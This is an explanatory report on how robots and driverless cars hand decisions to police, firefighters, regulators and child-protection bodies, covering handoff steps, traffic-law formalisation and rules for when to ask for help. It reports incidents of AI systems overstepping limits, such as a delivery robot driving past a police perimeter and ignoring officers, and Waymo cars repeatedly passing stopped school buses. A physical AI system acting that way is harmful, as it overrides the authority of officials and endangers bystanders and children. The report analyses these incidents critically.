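# When AI systems that act in the physical world must hand decisions to the law, safety officers, regulators and child-protection authorities

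## What is a handoff to an authority?

In a handoff to an authority, a machine passes a decision, along with the information needed to make it, to a person or body with the legal power to decide. The need for a handoff arises when a driverless car meets a police officer in the road, or when a warehouse robot has just injured a worker. It may also arise when a home robot's camera picks up signs that somebody is hurting a child. In such cases, at least part of the decision about what happens next belongs to someone outside the company that runs the machine. Driverless cars have the most developed rules for handoffs, while robots that might report harm to a child have the fewest.

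In this report, physical AI systems are AI systems that sense their surroundings and act on them through a body or a vehicle. Many writers use "embodied AI" to mean much the same thing. *Embodied AI in Action* (Li, Schmitt and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from a panel at an automotive engineering congress, describes it for non-specialists as AI that can do something physical. Its examples include autonomous vehicles, warehouse robots and drones that inspect infrastructure. *Physical AI* (Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) defines the field more widely, requiring a system to perceive physical conditions, keep some representation of what its actions would cause, intervene, and use the result to correct itself. A traffic-control network that retimes signals across a city could qualify, although it has no single body. The narrower sense is more useful for discussing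 handoffs, because a machine with a body or wheels is the kind a firefighter might encounter on a road.

### Why a machine's mistake differs from a chatbot's

*Physical AI* uses the example of picking up a glass to distinguish describing an action from carrying it out. A chatbot can explain the action correctly, but a robot has to estimate the glass's weight, find a stable grip and notice when the glass begins to slip, and a mistake can break the glass. The paper also notes that the physical world generally can't be reset both exactly and easily, which matters a good deal for handoffs. Engineers can restart a simulation from a saved state, but they may not be able to restore a contaminated sample or a damaged component at all.

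Speed is another difference. A poor recommendation from software may be only an inconvenience, as Li and colleagues put it, while a similar error in a vehicle or an industrial machine can have immediate physical consequences. These can also affect people who are not customers. *Embodied AI* (Perlo, Robey and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a peacekeeping robot that mistakenly injures a passer-by who never agreed to deal with the robot and may not have known it was there.

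Chatbots also cause harm, and Perlo and colleagues acknowledge that many risks of embodied AI extend those of purely digital systems. But a chatbot's bad advice usually does harm only if a person acts on it, and that person can choose to ignore it. When a robot moves its own arm or wheels, no one has that chance, so the handoff to whoever is entitled to decide should happen before the robot moves.

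A chatbot that refuses a request leaves things as they were, but a physical machine can't stay out of a situation by refusing to act. For example, a car that stops in front of a fire station blocks the station.

### The user, the operator and the authority

Three sorts of people might receive a question from a machine, and much confusion comes from treating them as interchangeable.

The user is the person the machine serves, such as a customer waiting for a parcel. Users can decide matters of preference, like whether the parcel goes to the front door or the back.

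The operator is the company or person legally answerable for the machine. Laws use different words for this role (manufacturer, permit holder, deployer, employer), and one machine may have several operators. Operators often employ remote assistants, who advise or direct the machine from a distance. A remote assistant can confirm from a camera image that an object in the lane is an empty bag, or choose a way round a badly parked van.

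An authority is a person or body with legal power to decide or give directions in the situation, such as a police officer, a labour inspector, a regulator or a child-protection agency. A remote assistant is not an authority, however skilled they are at reading camera images. If the fire service has closed a street, the assistant and their employer must obey the closure like everyone else.

A handoff to an authority is easy to confuse with a handoff to a remote assistant, because the assistant often relays the message to the authority. A company can then truthfully report that a human was involved in the decision, even though that person had no power to make it. Whether a handoff took place depends on who made the decision and what power they had to make it, regardless of who was on the call. It is also a mistake to send an authority questions that a remote assistant could handle. A police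 officer who has to deal with questions about parcels and parked vans has less time for police work.

*The Authority Resolution Framework* (Shariff, 2026) tries to define the right to decide precisely enough for software to use. It links an actor, an action, the object acted on, the context in which the permission holds and the chain of justification behind it, and it scores how far authority on paper departs from authority in practice. Shariff, an independent researcher, developed it mainly for office software and extends it to robots and vehicles. Nobody has validated the scoring method, and the planned pilot had not taken place when the paper appeared, so it is weak support for any particular design. The paper also observes that organisations have long relied on human judgement where no system enforces their written rules, and this applies well to robots. A human courier will stop for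 a firefighter's raised hand even if the courier company never wrote a procedure for it, whereas a robot has to be built to do so.

### Four recipients

Decisions that do not belong to the machine or its operator go, broadly, to one of four places.

Often nobody has to ask an authority at the time, because a standing rule (a law or regulation) has settled the decision in advance. One example is the duty to give way to an ambulance with its siren on. Calling the law a "recipient" is a little loose, since nothing is sent to it and the operator has to build the rule into the machine beforehand. A rule also may not fit the situation. In *Embodied AI in Action*, a panel pointed out that human drivers and automated systems alike may need to cross a double yellow line to avoid a hazard, and wanted regulators to require an open ranking of principles instead of rigid enforcement. The example is fair,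 but the panel drew partly on industry, which would gain from the extra latitude.

A workplace safety officer can stop work and allow it to restart. Safety officers are a borderline case because they are commonly on the employer's payroll, and their power comes from statute in some places and from the employer in others. They count as authorities only as far as the law gives them power to decide. Public labour inspectors may have their own powers over the same site.

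A regulator permits machines to operate and can suspend that permission. It usually acts more slowly than a police officer at a junction, and it depends on what operators report to it.

Child-protection authorities investigate referrals. A referral is a report that tells an authority of a suspected danger or offence and leaves the response to that authority. An order is a direction that an authority gives about a particular situation, such as an officer's signal to turn into a side street. A false referral is a report made when there was nothing to report, and it may lead investigators to visit a family that has done nothing wrong. A missed referral is a failure to report when a report was due. In many countries, the law requires certain people, known as mandated reporters and often including teachers and doctors, to report suspected child abuse or neglect.

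Legal duties in this field fall on people and companies. A mandated reporter, for example, is a person. A court cannot usefully fine a robot, and a robot has no licence to lose. "The machine must stop for the police" is therefore shorthand for somebody's duty to build, maintain and run a machine that stops. It is often hard to say who has that duty. Perlo and colleagues imagine a highly autonomous surgical robot that removes a healthy organ by mistake, and ask whom the patient should blame and how to collect damages. They want lawmakers to clarify liability. Their example leaves open how a court would divide the blame among the hospital, the manufacturer and the surgeon, but it gives no reason to blame the robot.

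### The six steps of a handoff route

The handoff route is the full sequence of steps in a handoff: detection, safe state, notice, decision, resumption and record. In an invented example, a delivery robot is carrying dinner along the pavement to a flat in Mill Street. Firefighters have closed the street with tape and a parked engine because of a kitchen fire at number 12, and a hose runs across the pavement. The robot's map still shows the street as open.

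The robot first has to recognise that the tape, the fire engine and the people in helmets mean the area is closed, rather than just treating them as objects to avoid. A robot that treats the tape as an obstacle may find a gap through a driveway and continue towards the fire without hitting anything. It can also mistake a ribbon outside a birthday party for a closure and wait there for half an hour.

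The robot then enters a safe state, a condition that keeps risk low while it is unable or not allowed to continue. (For road vehicles, this is usually called a "minimal risk condition".) Here that probably means stopping short of the tape and off to one side. If the robot is programmed only to stop where it is, it may stop on top of the hose or in the doorway that the crew needs.

The robot has to notify both the firefighters and the remote assistant. The firefighters need some sign that it has stopped and a way to reach the people who run it, perhaps a telephone number on its side. The remote assistant needs its position, the camera images and the reason for the stop. The handoff can fail if the mobile signal drops or the telephone number leads to a customer-service queue. A badly designed system might send a message only to the customer, to say that the delivery will be late.

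The decision belongs to the officer in charge of the fire, or to a firefighter acting for that officer, who may want the robot to stay put, turn back or take another street. The remote assistant passes on the instruction. If the assistant sends the robot through because the images seem to show that the fire is out, the assistant has taken over the fire service's decision. The robot might also mistake a bystander who waves it on for a firefighter. If the crew is too busy to answer, the robot does not have permission to go through, and a well-designed handoff route treats the lack of an answer that way.

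A robot should resume once someone with the power to reopen the street has done so and the robot has received word. Robots that restart on a timer, or because the wind has taken the tape down, do so without this authorization. A robot may also be left standing on the pavement until morning because the fire engine left and nobody released it.

The record of a handoff should include what the sensors registered, when the robot stopped, who gave which instructions, and when the robot moved again. If the log contains only "route delay, 34 minutes", the operator, the fire service and a regulator cannot tell whether the handoff was done well or only turned out well by luck.

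The steps depend on each other, and most of all on detection, because a robot that never detects the closure has nothing to trigger the other steps.

Something close to this happened in Chandler, Arizona, on 15 June 2026, when a DoorDash delivery robot called Dot drove into the scene of a weapons incident at a house. *Robot refuses to leave active SWAT scene in Arizona* (Geo News, 2026), which relied on a local station, reports that Dot passed a clear police perimeter and did not respond to officers' warnings to turn back. No one from DoorDash was there, so police had to contact the company, which sent a technician. *Scenă ireală în SUA*, in the Romanian newspaper Libertatea, adds that officers gave up trying to move the robot and turned back to the suspect. Dot stood still while they set off an explosive charge at a window. An employee took manual control only after the operation had ended,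 and steered the robot up a ramp into a lorry.

DoorDash's spokesperson said that Dot had behaved as intended because it stopped and waited safely while the authorities managed the scene. That may well be accurate, but it covers only one of the six steps. According to press accounts, detection had already failed by the time the robot stopped, and police had to contact the operator during an armed incident, rather than the other way round. Libertatea reports that the robot stopped in the line of fire, though nobody seems to have been harmed as a result. It also mentions two robots from another company, Serve Robotics, that drove into the middle of a police intervention earlier in the year, and a third that went past the tape into a fresh crime scene. The Chandler incident was therefore not a one-off, but these press stories are too few to show how often such incidents happen. For driverless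 cars, some rules now let emergency officials send operators an electronic directive to keep a fleet out of a zone, which reduces the reliance on detection by the machine.

### How many such machines there are in 2026

The largest numbers come from factories. The International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, published in September 2026, put the stock of industrial robots at a record 5 million in 2025, with more than 600,000 installed that year, 59% of them in China. These numbers are the least informative because many industrial robots lack the autonomy that would make them physical AI systems, as Perlo and colleagues note.

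Service robots are closer to the systems this report covers. Suppliers sold almost 250,000 of them for professional use in 2025, up 24% on the year before, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%*. About 117,500 of these went into transport and logistics, the category that includes delivery. Suppliers also sold nearly 34.2 million consumer robots, mostly household machines. These figures cover a sample of 238 suppliers, and the federation does not scale them up to the whole industry.

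Humanoid robots get a lot of attention, but the federation counted only about 7,000 full-size ones sold in 2025. Most current uses are specialised and often need a person to control the robot remotely. The federation's secretary general explained in The Straits Times' *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide* that many of the buyers were research institutions, or companies collecting data to improve AI models. The same article cites a Bank of America forecast of 90,000 shipments in 2026, which would be a very steep rise.

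Driverless cars are where the public encounters large numbers of machines with no person on board. Waymo, the American market leader, has roughly 4,000 cars and wants 20,000 by the end of 2027, according to a report by the news site Semafor, based on unnamed sources and cited by Stumpf in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*. Baidu's Apollo Go service had reached 30 cities in China and abroad by October 2026 and covered about 34 million autonomous kilometres in the third quarter, according to company results reported by 杨 (2026) in *百度Q3财报*.

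Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel by the end of June 2026. El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) gives the company's own comparison with human drivers in the same areas, in which Waymo's cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles and human drivers had 3.77, a reduction of 82%. The difference is large, even allowing for possible bias in the company's own figures. But crash rates do not measure whether a car stops in the right place at a police cordon, or how long an officer waits for someone to answer the phone.

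Even if those encounters are rare, they can happen every day. In *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, Hubbard (2026) used state regulatory data to count 1,528,823 driverless Waymo rides in California in September 2026, or about 51,000 a day. If one ride in ten thousand came upon a street that firefighters or police had closed, there would be about five handoffs a day in that state alone. This estimate leaves out the miles that the cars drive empty, which are nearly half of the total.

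## Which laws and whose orders bind the machine?

A standing rule affects what a machine does only after the operator's staff have found it, interpreted it and built it into the software. Lawmakers wrote most traffic law for human drivers, who fill its gaps with common sense, so operators also have to write down many rules that no statute contains. An order arrives while the machine is working, and somebody has to judge within seconds whether it is real and whether to follow it.

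### Finding the law that applies

Traffic law depends on where the vehicle is. The American company Aurora has put driverless lorries on a network that includes a route from Fort Worth to Phoenix, as Fischer (2026) notes in *Green Lights and Red Flags*. A lorry on that route passes through Texas, New Mexico and Arizona. An operator can attach rules to places on the vehicle's map, so that the vehicle switches to Arizona's rules at the border and picks up local ones, such as school-zone hours. Somebody then has to watch for changes in the law everywhere the fleet drives.

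Approval to sell a vehicle doesn't determine which traffic rules it must follow. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426*, which covers the approval of fully automated vehicles, requires manufacturers to document how they verified that the system respects traffic rules. But member states remain free to regulate how those vehicles circulate, so a manufacturer with one European approval still faces many national traffic codes. An EU text on driver assistance, published on EUR-Lex, states that such systems might not fully comply with traffic rules because the rules are complex and vary widely between countries. It relies on the driver to compensate, which isn't possible in a driverless car.

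In June 2026 the United Nations' World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations approved the first global regulations for fully automated driving, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) compares the two texts, a UN Regulation and a global technical regulation. The first binds the countries that apply it, such as EU members, Japan and South Korea. The second is a template for a wider group that includes the United States and China, and each country decides whether to use it. Both require the automated system to comply with traffic laws, and manufacturers must show that the system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver.

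Draft Regulation 185, the binding text, was not yet in force in October 2026. The United Nations (2026) sent it to the treaty's parties on 30 July and gave them six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, it will take effect around the end of January 2027, though not for countries that object or opt out. The meeting reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026) explain that the regulation relies more on the manufacturer's safety management, written safety case and monitoring after sale than on pass-or-fail tests. An assessor will therefore start from the manufacturer's account of what traffic law requires.

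### Federal law against state rules in the United States

In the United States, the argument is about who may write the rules. The federal government has traditionally regulated how manufacturers build vehicles, while the states have regulated drivers and traffic. The National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act bars a state from setting its own standard for an aspect of vehicle performance that a federal standard covers, unless the two are identical. This division made sense while the driver and the vehicle were separate. When software drives the car, a state rule about how the car behaves is also, in a sense, a rule about how the company builds it.

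California's rules of April 2026 require a two-way voice device for emergencies and a visible sign that the automated system is engaged. Inside Global Tech points out that such design requirements may fall under the authority of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle regulator, in which case federal law could override them. A state law that requires everyone on the road to stop for a school bus looks much safer from this challenge.

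The federal government wants more power to override state laws. In July 2026 the transportation secretary, Sean Duffy, asked Congress for a voluntary pilot programme with "preemptive authority to avoid a patchwork of State laws", according to Fischer. The patchwork burdens companies, since one that operates in ten states has to follow ten sets of rules and show each state that it does. But no federal safety rule for automated driving was in force when Inside Global Tech surveyed the field in May. If Congress displaced state rules before a federal standard existed, there might be nothing to replace them. NHTSA has begun work on a national performance standard with a three-year, $5 million partnership, so a finished standard is probably some way off.

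The UN template doesn't resolve the dispute either. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that each party is expected to start a national process to incorporate some or all of the text, or explain in writing why it can't. NHTSA is also updating its voluntary guidance, and one proposed chapter is called "Adherence to Multi-Jurisdictional Laws". Public comment on the topics runs until 31 July 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation.

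### From vague words to conditions

Once the operator knows which law applies, it still has to turn phrases like "safe distance" into something a computer can check. Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues (2020) did this for German motorway rules in *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*. Temporal logic is a notation for stating what must hold always, until some event, or within a set time. For example, it can express the rule that a car must keep a safe distance from the vehicle ahead at all times except for a few seconds after another vehicle cuts in.

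The safe distance itself comes from physics. If the vehicle ahead brakes hard, the car behind needs room to react and then stop without hitting it. In a simple version, the distance is

d = vt + v²/2b − u²/2c

where v is the car's own speed, t its reaction time and b its braking rate, while u and c are the speed and braking rate of the vehicle ahead. Suppose both are travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h), with a reaction time of half a second. If both brake equally well, the safe distance is 15 metres. If the engineer assumes that the car brakes at 6 metres per second squared and the vehicle ahead at 8, it is about 34 metres. Driving schools in Germany teach people to leave half the speedometer reading in metres, which would be 54.

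All three numbers are interpretations of the same vague duty, so whoever picks the braking rates is interpreting the law in a small way. A company has a reason to pick the shorter distance, since long gaps invite other drivers to cut in and make the ride slower. Writing the rule as a formula at least lets a regulator see the choice and challenge it.

Some words are harder to reduce to a formula. The draft UN regulation prohibits automated vehicles from disrupting traffic unreasonably, but a car joining a motorway makes other drivers slow down. A British proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) would clarify that such ordinary interactions are allowed. Proposed guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* asks manufacturers to explain how they apply the phrase "competent and careful", without presuming that any one method is best. Two companies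 could therefore satisfy the same regulation with rather different ideas of a careful driver.

China has gone further towards a checklist. A research institute under its Ministry of Public Security divides driving into 12 core tasks with 398 evaluation criteria, and tests them in simulation, on closed sites and on real roads. GlobalAutoRegs' *Innovation and Application of Testing Methodology on Traffic Rule Compliance* (2025) reports that officials were already using the results in a pilot for cars that still need a driver on standby. These criteria make it easier to compare companies, but they won't settle what a car should do when two rules conflict.

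### Ranking rules that conflict

In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) proposed a method for handling such conflicts. A rulebook is a set of rules with an order of priority. Under each rule, every possible path of the car gets a score for how badly it breaks that rule, with zero for full compliance. A path is at least as good as another if, for every rule it breaks worse, the other path breaks some higher-ranked rule worse. The order can be partial, so engineers don't have to rank two rules against each other if they see no reason to.

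As an invented example, take a driverless car in the only open lane of a road, with a concrete barrier on its left. On its right are a solid line and a hard shoulder. An ambulance comes up behind with its siren on. A stranded motorist is standing on the shoulder just ahead, next to a broken-down car. The operator has ranked four rules, from the most important down:

| Rule, and how the car measures a breach | Stay in lane to the next exit | Cross the line at once | Pass the motorist, then cross |
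|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Keep 1.5 m from people (metres short) | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 2. Give way to the ambulance (seconds of delay) | 60 | 3 | 8 |
| 3. Don't cross a solid line (metres driven over it) | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| 4. Avoid delay to the passenger (seconds) | 0 | 10 | 10 |

Crossing at once would clear the lane fastest, but rule 1 forbids it because the car would come within half a metre of a person. Under rule 2, the car takes whichever of the two remaining paths delays the ambulance less, which is 8 seconds instead of 60. It passes the motorist, then pulls over the line to let the ambulance by. The solid line doesn't affect the choice because a higher rule has already decided it.

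This also shows a weakness of strict ranking. If staying in the lane delayed the ambulance by 9 seconds instead of 60, the car would still drive 30 metres over the line to save one second. Engineers can soften this by treating small differences as ties, but then they have to choose a threshold for "small", which brings back some of the vagueness they removed from the law.

Ranking one rule above another is also different from a lawful exception. If the local code allows drivers to cross the line to make way for an ambulance, the exception belongs inside rule 3, and the car commits no breach. If the code has no such exception, an operator who ranks rule 2 higher has decided in advance to break the law in some situations. Whether a ranking is lawful can therefore vary by country. Britain's Highway Code, for example, tells drivers to let emergency vehicles pass while complying with all traffic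 signs, so someone who runs a red light to clear the way can still commit an offence.

There is some evidence that rulebooks capture what people want from a driver. In *The Reasonable Crowd* (2021), Helou, Dusi and colleagues asked people to choose between different ways of driving through 92 traffic scenarios. Using 14 driving rules, they compared a handmade rulebook with models trained on those choices, and found the rulebook easy to interpret without giving up too much accuracy. But the driving people prefer isn't always lawful. The engineering panel that wanted regulators to require an open ranking of principles had a better answer to who should approve the order of the rules, since otherwise each company decides it alone.

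### Law-following AI

Translating laws into code by hand is slow, and nobody could do it for every law that a general-purpose robot might break. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) takes a broader approach, arguing that AI agents in high-stakes settings, especially government, should be designed to refuse illegal actions even when the people they serve ask for them. Language models can already read statutes, so the agents could follow laws as written. The proposal would place legal duties directly on the agents.

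The paper is mainly about agents that do computer work. I think extending it to vehicles and robots is natural enough in principle, but the objections apply differently to machines with bodies.

One objection is that the law is often unclear until a court has ruled, so an agent that relies on its own reading may refuse lawful requests or permit unlawful ones. This applies to cars too, as the safe-distance example shows. Another objection is that many crimes depend on what a person knew or intended, and it is unclear what knowledge or intent means for software. This problem matters less on the road, where many offences require no intent.

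Some laws pose a harder problem because legislators wrote them expecting people to break them sometimes. A car that never exceeds the speed limit may become an obstacle on a road where everyone else does. Critics can also point to unjust laws. Officials can check a government by refusing to carry out a cruel policy, and replacing them with perfectly obedient machines would remove that check. O'Keefe and colleagues include core parts of constitutional law among the laws agents should follow, but this helps only where the constitution protects people and courts enforce it.

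For physical machines, duties on the agent itself seem the weakest part of the proposal, because they could let an operator blame the robot for the company's design choices. A car also can't look up the law in the half-second before it brakes. A language model could be more useful beforehand, by checking the operator's rules against new legislation and flagging conflicts for a lawyer.

### Waymo and the school buses

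The rule about stopped school buses can be applied with almost none of this theory. Waymo's cars repeatedly failed to stop for school buses with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm. All 50 states require vehicles to stop in that situation, as NHTSA told the company in the case described in CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses*.

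An Atlanta television station aired video of one such passing in September 2025, and NHTSA opened an investigation in October. The school district in Austin, Texas, then reported 19 more, according to Michigan Public (2025). Waymo had found a software fault that could make a car slow or stop for a bus and then drive on, and it updated the software on 17 November. In early December it announced a recall but refused a request from Texas authorities to suspend service around schools, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). The recall covered 3,067 vehicles.

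The district recorded another violation on 1 December, after the update, and its spokesperson said in Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars* that the changes had not resolved the problem. By January 2026 the count in Austin had passed 20, and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) opened a second federal investigation. None of the incidents known by then involved a collision. Unlike NHTSA, the NTSB can't force a company to act, but companies usually adopt its recommendations, as Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026) notes.

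In the best-documented case, on 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was picking up children, according to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The car sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. Two days later, the school district reported another passing, of a bus on a special-needs route.

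The car had acted correctly before it asked for help. Texas law already specified what had to happen next. The assistant had no power to waive that law, but its wrong answer to a factual question had the same effect. A safer design might keep the car in place until the bus retracts its arms, or require a second opinion before the car passes anything that looks like a school bus. Either would delay the passenger by about a minute.

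The headline of School Bus Fleet's *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo’s Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026) overstates the finding, since the preliminary report of March 2026 left the cause open. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months. He also thinks the December recall did not fully fix the problem, and the January incidents support this view.

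Waymo says that its cars do better around school buses than human drivers. Five human drivers passed the same bus on 12 January, and officials in Austin say that people committed the vast majority of the district's thousands of stop-arm violations. Waymo's claim may be true, but these counts don't establish it, because there are far more human drivers and the counts don't show how often either group met a stopped bus. Unlike one driver's bad habit, a software fault can also recur in every car that runs the same software.

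### Who may give an order, and how to check

An order can override a standing rule. Under the 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, which most European countries have joined, instructions from officials directing traffic take priority over signs, lights, road markings and ordinary traffic rules. In the rulebook above, an officer's order to stay in the lane would therefore rank above rules 2 and 3 but below the rule about people's safety.

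The UN's draft guidance refers to "road safety agents". GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* lists instructions they might give, such as to pull over, move out of the way or avoid a particular road, and channels they might use, such as sirens, audio messages and written signs. According to another proposal on GlobalAutoRegs, both the instructions and the channels depend on the country. A passer-by who directs traffic after a crash generally has no authority to give such instructions. Their gestures may still be good evidence that the road ahead is blocked, and a car can slow down for that reason without treating the gestures as orders.

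Governments and companies also disagree about who has to respond. The draft guidance would let manufacturers rely on remote staff or let the officer drive the car. A competing request on GlobalAutoRegs would make the automated system responsible for detecting instructions and responding to them, and would drop the examples of remote intervention for now. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* proposes that, in cars with a person ready to take over, handing that person control can be enough. Remote staff can understand an unusual instruction better than software can, but they cannot help if the connection fails.

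Checking at the roadside whether someone is a real officer mostly depends on appearances. The Vienna Convention requires officials directing traffic to be easy to identify at a distance, by day and night. A machine can look for several clues at once, such as a uniform, a marked vehicle, flashing lights and a road closure the city has already listed. People can imitate any one of these, and a real officer may lack some of them, as when an off-duty officer is first at a crash. A remote assistant can check by ringing the police control room on a number the operator already holds, not one supplied by the person giving the order.

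Digital orders can offer stronger proof. The authority signs a message with a secret key, and the operator checks the signature with a matching public key. A time limit and serial number stop anyone from reusing an old message. The message should also name the area it covers. A valid signature shows which key was used, but not whether the person using it had permission or whether the order was sensible.

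How much proof a machine requires should depend on what it is ordered to do. Stopping for a few minutes usually does little harm and is easy to undo, so a car can stop on fairly weak evidence. It should need much stronger evidence to drive through a red light or unlock its doors for a stranger. Even stopping carries some risk, because a car that stops for anyone in a bright jacket is easy to trap, possibly with a frightened passenger inside.

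### When the order is wrong

A forged order creates no duty to obey, but a machine may be unable to detect the forgery. If a car stops for an order that turns out to be forged, the operator should release the car quickly, report the matter to the police, and keep the evidence to improve its checks.

A genuine officer can give a mistaken order, for example by waving a car towards a flooded underpass they can't see from where they stand. The car shouldn't enter the water, but it shouldn't simply drive off in another direction either. It can stay put and connect the officer with a remote assistant, who explains the danger. The officer may know something the sensors haven't detected, such as that the water is only a few centimetres deep.

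Some orders go beyond an officer's powers. California's Vehicle Code makes it an offence to refuse a lawful order from a uniformed officer acting under the code, but whether an order is lawful can be disputed. An officer directing traffic can send a car down a side street, but that power doesn't necessarily let the officer demand footage from inside the car or order the car to take a passenger to a police station. The operator can obey the traffic direction at once and refer other demands to its lawyers, who can ask the police for a warrant if the law requires one.

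Authorities can also contradict each other. Suppose a police officer tells a car to stay at the scene of a crash as evidence, while an emergency directive of the kind California now allows requires the operator to clear its fleet from the area. Neither the car nor the remote assistant should simply obey the most recent order. Unless staying is dangerous, the car can wait while the operator asks the commander at the scene to resolve the conflict. Where the law establishes which authority prevails, the operator should have built that rule into the system beforehand.

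### Complying first and contesting later

Human drivers usually do best to obey a police officer now and complain afterwards. Labour arbitrators in the United States apply a similar principle to workers, "obey now, grieve later", with exceptions for orders that are dangerous or illegal. The case for obeying first is at least as strong for machines when the order is about traffic. The officer can often see more of the emergency than the car can, no court can review the order on the spot, and a two-tonne vehicle that delays complying is itself a hazard. If the order was wrong, the company can challenge it later with a full recording.

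But contesting an order later works only if the damage can be undone. A passenger whom the car has delivered to the wrong people can't recover the lost time, and private footage stays disclosed once somebody has seen it. Operators may also comply too readily, because refusing could annoy the agency that grants their permits, while most of the harm from obeying falls on the passenger. An operator that accepts an unlawful order electronically could also apply it to thousands of cars, whereas the same order to a human driver affects only one.

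It is therefore sensible for the car to obey orders to stop, move aside or keep out of an area by default, even before its operator has checked them, provided that it can do so without endangering anyone. If an order would put a person in danger, take a passenger somewhere against their will or give access to their belongings or data, the operator should check that the authority has the power to give it before the car obeys, and keep the car stopped in the meantime if that is safe.

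## How can a machine tell that a decision is not its own?

A machine should hand over a decision if the law gives it to somebody else. It should also hand over a decision that it is likely to get wrong, if somebody else would do better and can answer in time. Engineers need to build these two triggers separately, because the machine's confidence in its answer matters only to the second.

The delivery robot in Mill Street may calculate a 99.9% chance that it can pass the fire engine without touching a hose, and it may be right. It still has to stop, because the fire service has closed the street. On its next delivery, the robot can't tell which of two doorbells belongs to the customer. No law assigns that decision to anyone, but the robot should ask the customer, because if it guesses, it has an even chance of waking a neighbour.

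A machine needs both a list of decisions reserved for others and a rule that hands over a decision when the machine is uncertain. Without the list, it will drive through a police cordon unless it is uncertain. The list may fix that, but without the uncertainty rule the machine will guess at decisions the list doesn't cover.

### Recognising a reserved decision

The operator can list most reserved decisions in advance, such as entering a street that the emergency services have closed or leaving a crash scene after an officer has told the car to stay. The planning software should have no way to override the list, however good its reasons look.

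The machine still has to recognise that the situation in front of it is on the list, and its cameras can be wrong about that. Let r be the chance that a strip of tape marks a real closure. Driving through a real closure does harm W, and stopping for a party decoration costs a delay D. On average, stopping is better when

rW > (1 − r)D

If W is 1000 and D is 5, the robot should stop whenever r is above about half a per cent. So even a robot that is 95% sure the tape is a party decoration should stop. The formula doesn't include the robot's confidence that it could get past the tape safely.

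Such a low threshold will cause needless stops, and their number depends on how rare real closures are. Most of these stops cause little disruption if a remote assistant can look at the picture and see balloons. Because an assistant can be wrong, as one was about the school bus in Austin, it makes sense here too for the machine to get a second opinion before it disregards possible signs of a closure.

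### A rule for uncertain decisions

For decisions that nobody has reserved, the machine can compare the expected cost of acting with the expected cost of asking. Let p be the machine's chance of error, q the authority's chance of error, H the harm that an error does, and D the cost of the delay, including the time of whoever answers. If the machine acts, the expected harm is pH. If it hands over, the expected cost is qH + D. It should hand over when the second figure is smaller, which means

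(p − q)H > D

Suppose p is 0.02, q is 0.005 and H is 1000, with H and D measured in the same unit. The machine's errors would cause 20 units of harm on average and the authority's would cause 5, so a handoff would prevent 15. The machine should hand over the decision if the delay would cause 5 units of harm, but act if it would cause 40.

With a delay cost of 40, a handoff would become worthwhile if H rose above about 2,667 or p rose above 4.5%. A robot should therefore be more willing to ask before taking an irreversible action, even if it is unlikely to be wrong.

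Asking a person is pointless if their error rate, q, is as large as p, even when the answer is instant. The relevant q is the error rate on the questions the machine sends, which tend to be the hard ones. A remote assistant who identifies buses correctly 99.5% of the time in daylight may do much worse with the dark, blurred images that the machine is likely to need help with.

The same arithmetic can help choose whom to ask. Suppose a remote assistant has an error rate of 0.01 and a delay loss of 1, while the authority has the error rate of 0.005 used above and a delay loss of 5. With 1000 at stake, the expected loss is 11 from asking the assistant and 10 from asking the authority, so the authority is slightly better. With only 200 at stake, the expected loss is 3 from asking the assistant, 4 if the machine acts alone and 6 from asking the authority. Questions with little at stake should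 therefore usually stay within the company.

None of this applies to reserved decisions. At a closed street with a delay cost of 40, a robot following the formula would go through, but a slow answer from the firefighters isn't permission.

### Conformal prediction and KnowNo

The rule is easy to apply with a good estimate of p, but a good estimate is hard to get. A language model that assigns 98% confidence to its answers isn't necessarily wrong 2% of the time. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit et al., 2023) addresses this problem with conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns unreliable confidence scores into a shortlist of options with a guaranteed error rate. The paper's system, KnowNo, used language models that are now several generations old, but the guarantee doesn't depend on which model a robot uses.

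In one example, a person tells a robot to put the bowl in the microwave, but there are two bowls on the counter, one plastic and one metal. The language model proposes four possible next steps, labelled A to D, and the software adds a fifth option for anything not listed. The model then has to pick a letter, and the software reads the probability the model gives to each one.

To calibrate the system, people mark the right option in a set of example scenarios, typically 400. Each scenario's score is 1 minus the model's confidence in the right option, so higher scores are worse. The engineers choose a tolerable error rate ε and sort the N scores from lowest to highest. The threshold is the score at position (N + 1)(1 − ε), with the position rounded up to a whole number. With 400 scenarios and an error rate of 15%, that is the 341st score.

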